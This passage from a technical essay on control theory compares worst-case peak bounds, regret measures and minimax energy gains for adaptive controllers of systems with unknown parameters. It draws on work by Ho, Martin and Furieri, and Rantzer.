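2. **It uses the most harmful growth factor.** The controller now chooses u(1). One of the two values a = Δ and a = −Δ gives ax(1) the same sign as u(1), or else u(1) is zero and either value will do. With w(1) also pushing in that direction, the size of x(2) is Δ|x(1)| + |u(1)| + 1, which is at least 1 + Δ.

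The argument also holds if the adversary fixes a at the start instead of in the second round. The controller's first two actions are the same for a = Δ and a = −Δ, so at least one of these two systems would still defeat it. Choosing actions at random does not help the controller, since the expected peak is still at least 1 + Δ in the worst case.

If a were known, the controller could set u(t) = −ax(t) and cancel everything except the latest disturbance, so the peak would be 1. The additional Δ is due to uncertainty about a.

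### Acting on the midpoint

After each round, the controller can work out which values of a fit the data. The disturbance was x(t+1) − ax(t) − u(t), and its size is at most 1. If x(t) is not zero, a must therefore lie within 1/|x(t)| of

(x(t+1) − u(t))/x(t).

The larger the state, the more precisely it determines a. A state of 4 determines a to within 0.25, while a state of 0.1 determines it only to within 10.

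Ho's controller keeps the interval of all parameter values that fit every round so far. It plays u(t) = −m(t)x(t), where m(t) is the midpoint of this interval. This is certainty equivalence with the midpoint as the estimate.

Let L(t) be the length of the interval. The midpoint is wrong by at most L(t)/2, so

|x(t+1)| ≤ L(t)|x(t)|/2 + 1.

Ho calls the product L(t)|x(t)| the exposure. Four steps show that the exposure never exceeds 2Δ, which implies that the peak is at most 1 + Δ. The steps cover the case where x(t) is not zero and the next state, y = x(t+1), is not negative. The case where y is negative follows by symmetry.

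1. Let e = (a − m(t))x(t) be the part of the motion that the controller failed to cancel, and let r be half the exposure. Before the controller sees y, e can be anything from −r to r.
2. Since y = e + w(t), e must lie within 1 of y. The values that remain form an interval of some length μ between y − 1 and r. Hence y ≤ r + 1 − μ. The length μ is also at most 2 and at most 2r.
3. It follows that μy ≤ μ(r + 1 − μ) ≤ 2r. The last inequality holds because 2r − μ(r + 1 − μ) = (2 − μ)r − μ(1 − μ), which is at least μ²/2 when r ≥ μ/2.
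4. An interval of length μ for e corresponds to one of length μ/|x(t)| for a. The new exposure is therefore at most μy/|x(t)| ≤ 2r/|x(t)| = L(t), and L(t) never exceeds 2Δ.

If x(t) is zero, the controller does nothing, the next state is at most 1 in size, and the exposure is again at most L(t).

The peak depends on the width of the initial interval, not on how unstable the system is. If the designer knows that a lies between 49 and 51, the best peak is 2, even though the state would grow about fiftyfold per round without control.

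### The worst case for Δ = 3

With Δ = 3 the best achievable peak is 4. The adversary reaches it with a = 3 and disturbances of +1.

| Round t | State x(t) | Values of a that fit the data | Action u(t) | Disturbance w(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 to 3 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 to 3 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 only | −12 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 only | −3 | +1 |

The jump from 1 to 4 shows that a lies between 3 and 5. The designer already knew that a was at most 3, so a must be 3. From round 3 onwards the state never exceeds 1.

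The adversary could instead choose a disturbance that reveals less about a. With w(1) = −1, the state reaches only 2 in round 2, and a can still be anything from 1 to 3. The controller then assumes the midpoint, a = 2, and plays −4. Since a is really 3, the next state can be 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. This peak is lower than the one from the single large jump, and reaching it also reveals a.

### The price of probing

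The linear regulators with random disturbances used small deliberate variations to learn. In Ho's problem, such a probe at the start always raises the worst-case peak. If the first action has size η, the lower-bound argument gives a peak of at least

1 + (1 + η)Δ,

and Ho shows that a controller can attain this figure. For Δ = 3, a probe of 0.5 raises the peak from 4 to 5.5. The probe enlarges the state immediately, and the system can multiply that increase by Δ before the controller has learned anything from it.

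A controller that experiments and then fixes its gain permanently does worse. Ho proves that its peak is at least 1 + 2Δ when Δ ≥ 1, which is 7 in the example. If its probes at a zero state never exceed 1, its peak is infinite. The adversary can cancel each probe with an equal and opposite disturbance, so the state stays at zero and the experiment reveals nothing. The controller then fixes a gain that is wrong by at least Δ for some possible a, and the adversary can make the state grow without limit. Random disturbances would not cancel the probes reliably, which is one reason experiments work in the stochastic regulators.

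Optimism doesn't help here either. Once a is known, the best achievable peak is the same for every a, so optimism gives no basis for choosing among the plausible values. If the controller breaks ties by choosing an endpoint of the interval, its worst-case peak is at least 4Δ − 1. For example, if Δ = 3 and the controller first assumes a = 3 when the true value is −3, the adversary can drive the state from 1 to −5 and then to 11.

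These results apply to a system whose input has a known effect and is not penalized, and to a controller judged only by its peak. Ho does not claim that exploration is harmful in adversarial problems generally. The exact peak is unknown for systems with several state variables, but Ho conjectures that with n variables it grows roughly like Δⁿ.

### Low regret with unbounded peaks

Ho also argues that regret cannot certify safety. The cost of round t is |x(t)|. The comparator faces the same disturbances as the learner but knows a and plays u(t) = −ax(t), so its state always equals the latest disturbance.

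Suppose a controller has learned the value of a but still adds a probe of size √t in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each probe moves the state away from zero for one round, and the next action brings it back. By round 1,048,576 the controller has made 21 probes, which add at most about 3,500 to its cost, or 0.003 per round. The last probe moves the state by 1,024. Each doubling of the run adds another probe, about 1.4 times as large as the one before, so the peak grows without limit.

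Ho constructs a controller of this kind that is not given a, and proves that its regret is of order √T for every a and every sequence of disturbances. The late probes serve no purpose, since the controller already has a very precise estimate of a, but a bound on regret doesn't rule them out.

The regret can grow even more slowly if the cost is the number of rounds in which the state exceeds 1 + ε, for some fixed ε. Each late probe, however large, causes at most three such rounds. If the probes occur in rounds 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, only five fall within the first million rounds, and regret grows like log log T.

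### Linear regret with the best possible peak

The midpoint controller has the opposite problem. Let Δ = 9, so that its worst-case peak is 10, the lowest possible. The adversary chooses a = 1 and a first disturbance of 0.1, with no disturbances after that.

The state moves to 0.1. All values of a from −9 to 9 are still possible, so the midpoint is 0 and the controller does nothing. With a = 1 the state stays at 0.1. This observation fits every a for which |0.1 − 0.1a| ≤ 1, or −9 ≤ a ≤ 11. It excludes none of the possible values, so the midpoint is still 0 and the next round is identical.

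The comparator removes the displacement in one step and then incurs no cost. The midpoint controller incurs a cost of 0.1 per round indefinitely, so its regret is 0.1(T − 1), or 99.9 after 1,000 rounds. For any Δ ≥ 1, the same kind of run gives a regret of 1/(Δ + 1) per round. Measuring cost by the square of the state reduces the rate to 0.01 per round for Δ = 9, but regret still grows linearly.

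The preferred controller therefore depends on the measure.

| Measure | Midpoint controller | Controller with growing probes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case peak | 1 + Δ | No limit |
| Regret in rounds with a state above 1 + ε | Bounded | Order log T |
| Regret in total size of the state | Order T | Order √T |

### Regret among controllers that are already safe

Both examples are correct, but they affect the safe-oracle standard differently, because that standard uses regret only to compare controllers that are already uniformly safe. Suppose safety requires the size of the state to stay within a limit M. The controller with growing probes eventually exceeds any finite limit, so the standard excludes it regardless of its regret. The first half of Ho's argument applies to regret used on its own.

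The second half is also consistent with the standard. With Δ = 9 and M = 10, the midpoint controller is uniformly safe but has linear regret, which means only that a safe controller can perform poorly, as the cautious controllers did in several earlier cases.

Safety does not require this particular loss, as a small change to the controller shows. Suppose the controller follows the midpoint rule, except that it plays u(1) = 0.7 instead of 0 if x(1) is exactly 0.1. Whatever the adversary does next, the exposure after this probe is at most 16.9, below the cap of 18, so the worst-case peak is still 10. Ho's proof that the controller must not probe covers the start of the run and moments of maximal exposure, and a state of 0.1 is far from maximal exposure.

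In the run with a = 1, the state now goes from 0.1 to 0.8 and stays there for one more round. That second observation leaves only values of a from −0.25 to 2.25. The midpoint is 1, the true value, and the controller brings the state to zero. Its regret is 1.6 however long the run lasts, whereas the original rule's regret is 99.9 after 1,000 rounds.

The adversary could avoid this probe by starting from a slightly different state, so the example does not establish anything about regret over all runs. Ho proves linear regret for the midpoint controller, not for every controller with the lowest possible peak. It remains open whether one controller can achieve that peak and keep regret growing slowly in every run.

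Part of the objection still stands, because regret does not help determine which limits a learner can meet. With Δ = 9 and M = 5, the oracle is safe for every a because it never lets the state exceed 1. No learner is uniformly safe in this case, so there is no safe learner to compare with the oracle. Ho's theorem puts the exact boundary at M = 1 + Δ, below which no uniformly safe controller exists. Many of the regret theorems in earlier sections assume that the designer already has a safe controller, so they do not address this question.

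Regret also doesn't distinguish between peaks below the limit, except through their effect on total cost. If Δ = 3 and M = 20, a controller with a peak of 19 can have lower regret than one with a peak of 4. This is acceptable if every state up to 20 is harmless. If damage increases steadily with the peak, the designer should lower the limit or minimise the peak directly.

### A comparator that knows future disturbances

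Ho's comparator, like the safe oracle, cannot foresee disturbances. *Safe Control with Minimal Regret* (Martin, Furieri and colleagues, 2022) uses a stronger comparator that knows every future disturbance and picks the best sequence of actions for them. The learner in that paper also knows the dynamics, so regret measures what it loses by not foreseeing the disturbances, rather than by not knowing the model.

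This regret can grow linearly even when there is nothing to learn about the system. Let x(t+1) = u(t) + w(t), where each disturbance is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the cost of a round be x(t+1)² + u(t)². The best controller without foresight sets u(t) = 0 and incurs a cost of 1 per round. A controller that knows w(t) in advance sets u(t) = −w(t)/2 and incurs a cost of 0.5. The gap stays at 0.5 per round however much data the first controller collects.

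For a known system, Martin and colleagues compute the linear controller that minimises the largest regret over all disturbance sequences whose squares sum to at most 1. Under a linear controller, the states and actions are linear in the disturbances, so regret is quadratic in them and its largest value is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. A semidefinite program can minimise that eigenvalue. The same program includes the safety limits as linear conditions, which must hold for every disturbance in a bounded set.

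In a simulation of a stable system over 30 rounds, Martin and colleagues compared this regret-minimising controller with two classical ones under the same safety limits. One minimises the average cost under random disturbances and the other minimises the worst-case cost. Each classical controller had the lowest cost under the disturbances it was designed for. The regret-minimising controller's cost was 11 per cent higher than the first's under Gaussian disturbances and 8 per cent higher than the second's under worst-case disturbances. Under seven other patterns, including constant, sinusoidal and stepped disturbances, both classical controllers had costs at least 40 per cent higher than the regret-minimising controller's.

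The comparator in this main version does not have to respect the safety limits, so regret also includes some of the performance lost by respecting them. Martin and colleagues offer an alternative in which the comparator must also be safe. With safety limits, there may be no single clairvoyant policy that is best for every disturbance sequence, as there is without them. The designer then has to choose one that is best on average or in the worst case.

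*On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (Martin, Furieri and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to a controller that repeatedly recomputes its plan as it runs, and proved stability and safety for it. *Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems* (2023) extended the method to uncertain dynamics, using a comparator that knows both the true parameters and the disturbances. Its regret therefore combines the loss from not knowing the model with the loss from not knowing future disturbances.

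### Bounding total energy

Minimax adaptive control uses neither regret nor the peak. Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, looks for a controller that starts from a zero state and guarantees

(total cost of states and actions) ≤ γ² × (total of squared disturbances)

for every model in a finite class, where the cost is quadratic. The number γ is the gain from disturbances to errors, and a smaller gain is better. The controller picks the model with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors so far and uses the gain designed for it. It doesn't need a stabilising controller at the start.

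A bound on the gain also protects against errors outside the model class. By the small gain theorem, a feedback loop of two systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1. In one of Rantzer's examples, a controller pushes an object back and forth without knowing which way its input pushes. No linear controller can stabilise the object, but the adaptive one can, with a gain of at most 19. Neglected dynamics with a gain below 1/19 therefore cannot destabilise the loop.

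The same bound only weakly limits a single excursion. Over 10,000 rounds with disturbances of size 1, a gain of 6 in the size of the state limits the sum of squared states to 360,000, which still allows one state of 600. The disturbances may also grow without bound. In Rantzer's example, the worst disturbance grows exponentially, which keeps the current state large compared with past data and prevents the controller from identifying the direction of its input with confidence. Ho's adversary cannot do this because its disturbances never exceed 1.

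Probing can be optimal under the energy criterion. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) gives an exact solution to a problem in which both the dynamics and the sign of the input's effect are unknown. In one dimension, the system is x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t), where a is α or −α and b is 1 or −1. The lowest achievable gain is α + √(1 + α²), about 6.2 for α = 3.

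Suppose the state is 1, α is 3 and the controller has no data yet. An optimal first action is to toss a coin between +3 and −3. Ignoring the disturbance, the next state has size 0 or 6 with equal probability, so its expected square is 18. If the controller always chose +3, the adversary could pick signs that always lead to 6, with a square of 36. Doing nothing would lead to a state of 3, with a square of only 9, but the controller would learn nothing about b. Once the data give strong enough evidence, the optimal policy stops randomising and acts on its best estimate.

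Ho points to this result as evidence that exploration can be worthwhile under an energy criterion. But the two problems also differ in what is unknown. Ho's controller knows the effect of its input, so it can infer a from the motion of the state without probing. In Rantzer's problem, the controller can learn the sign of b only by using the input. If |a| is greater than 1, a controller that never acts cannot keep the peak finite either.

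*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extends the approach to a bounded continuous set of possible input vectors, where the rest of the dynamics are known. In a simulation of an unstable system with two state variables, the controller did nothing for three steps, because the state was in a region where exploration was not worthwhile. It then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned the input vector.

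In *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control*, Renganathan, Iannelli and Rantzer (2023) connect this criterion with regret by comparing Rantzer's controller for a finite model class with the controller that has the best worst-case performance on the true model. They measure regret by the distance between the two controllers' trajectories. An adversary can choose disturbances that make the adaptive controller select the wrong model in every round, but these may have to be large and are not necessarily the most damaging. Renganathan and colleagues prove that regret still grows more slowly than T. They suggest using regret to find where a controller could improve, but do not recommend it as a measure of robustness.

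For the shaft between electromagnets, the worst-case peak determines how much clearance the housing needs. Once the engineer fixes the clearance, regret against the safe oracle shows how much performance each certified controller loses by starting without the true model of the shaft. A comparator with foresight is more useful if the engineer knows the shaft well but cannot predict the pattern of disturbances. A bound on the energy gain matters most if the real shaft also bends and vibrates in ways the model leaves out.
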